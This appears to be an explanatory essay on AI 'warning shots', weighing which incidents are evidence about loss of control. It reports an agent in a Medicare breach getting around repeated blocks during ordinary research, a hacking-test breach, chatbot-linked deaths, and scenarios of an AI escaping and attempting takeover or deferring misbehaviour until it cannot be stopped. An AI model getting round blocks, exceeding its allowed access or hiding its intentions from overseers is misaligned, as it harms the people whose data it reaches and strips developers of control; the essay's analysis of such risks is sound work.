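Specialists who worry about catastrophe often pay most attention to events that would frighten few other people. They look for events that reveal something new about what AI systems can do or whether anyone can control them, which often doesn't depend on the number of victims.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that developers will be unable to keep advanced models within the limits they set, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An event should change this belief according to how much more likely the event would be if the belief were true than if it were false. If an agent copying itself outside its developer's control would be three times as likely, seeing it happen should raise the odds to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43%. If deaths linked to chatbots would be only 1.2 times as likely, they should raise the odds to 0.30, a probability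 of 23%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an event without victims can be better evidence about control than one in which people die.

The factor of 1.2 is arguably too low. No company wants its chatbot to encourage suicide, so a chatbot that does so is also out of its developer's control. But we can't tell from these deaths whether a model would evade its developer to complete a task.

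The Medicare breach provides some evidence about that, and in one respect it is more worrying than the Hugging Face hack, which happened during a test of hacking skills. The Medicare agent was doing ordinary research. When it was repeatedly blocked, it "didn't accept no for an answer", as Albanese put it, and found a way around the blocks.

The company also took almost two months to record what the agent had done. Someone worried about loss of control would want to know how often this happens, and whether the same model with its usual safeguards would have stopped. Most Australians had no reason to ask either question once they heard that their medical records were safe.

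Frightening events can also be very informative, but usually about one kind of danger. An engineered outbreak would be strong evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons, but weak evidence about whether AI would act against everyone's wishes. The weaknesses in encryption are evidence of how capable the models have become at mathematics, but no evidence about control, because the researchers were deliberately testing for such abilities.

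Many harmful incidents involve systems that are not very advanced. Hoffmann found that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability, and that many cases involved AI built for a single purpose. Public anger about these incidents could lead to rules that work well for hospital software or search engines but do not cover the most advanced models. The record of incidents makes this more likely, because the AI Incident Database, which Hoffmann used, relies on news reports and therefore contains too many of the cases that attract attention.

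Published warning-shot scenarios describe events meant to be both frightening and informative. In one, an AI system about as capable as a very clever politician escapes and tries to take over the world, but gets only as far as North Korea before someone stops it. In another, AI employees embezzle money, AI assistants threaten their users and AI soldiers desert. The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) shows swarms of tiny drones hunting down politicians and students. Its scenario is very easy to picture, but the film is a warning about people using weapons rather than AI escaping control.

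The North Korea scenario was partly meant to illustrate something that probably won't happen. Its author argued that only a narrow range of ability separates an AI too weak to do frightening damage from one too capable to fail. A system in that range would probably also realise that it might fail, and would wait. The author set a high standard for a warning shot, requiring it to change the minds of more than half the people who had dismissed the danger.

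A critic replied that the range is much wider if an AI only has to kill many people or frighten those who hear about it. The critic also argued that AI systems will not all share one plan or the patience to carry it out. The critic expected many visible failures, from embezzlement to desertion, and expected companies to work hard to fix them because unreliable AI is bad for business.

But fixing visible failures may not remove the dangerous ones. The critic thought that developers might gradually eliminate every kind of misbehaviour except the kind an AI puts off until nobody can stop it. Incidents would then become rarer while the worst risk remained. Most people would probably take the decline as a sign that AI had become safe, and specialists would have lost the small failures they learn from.
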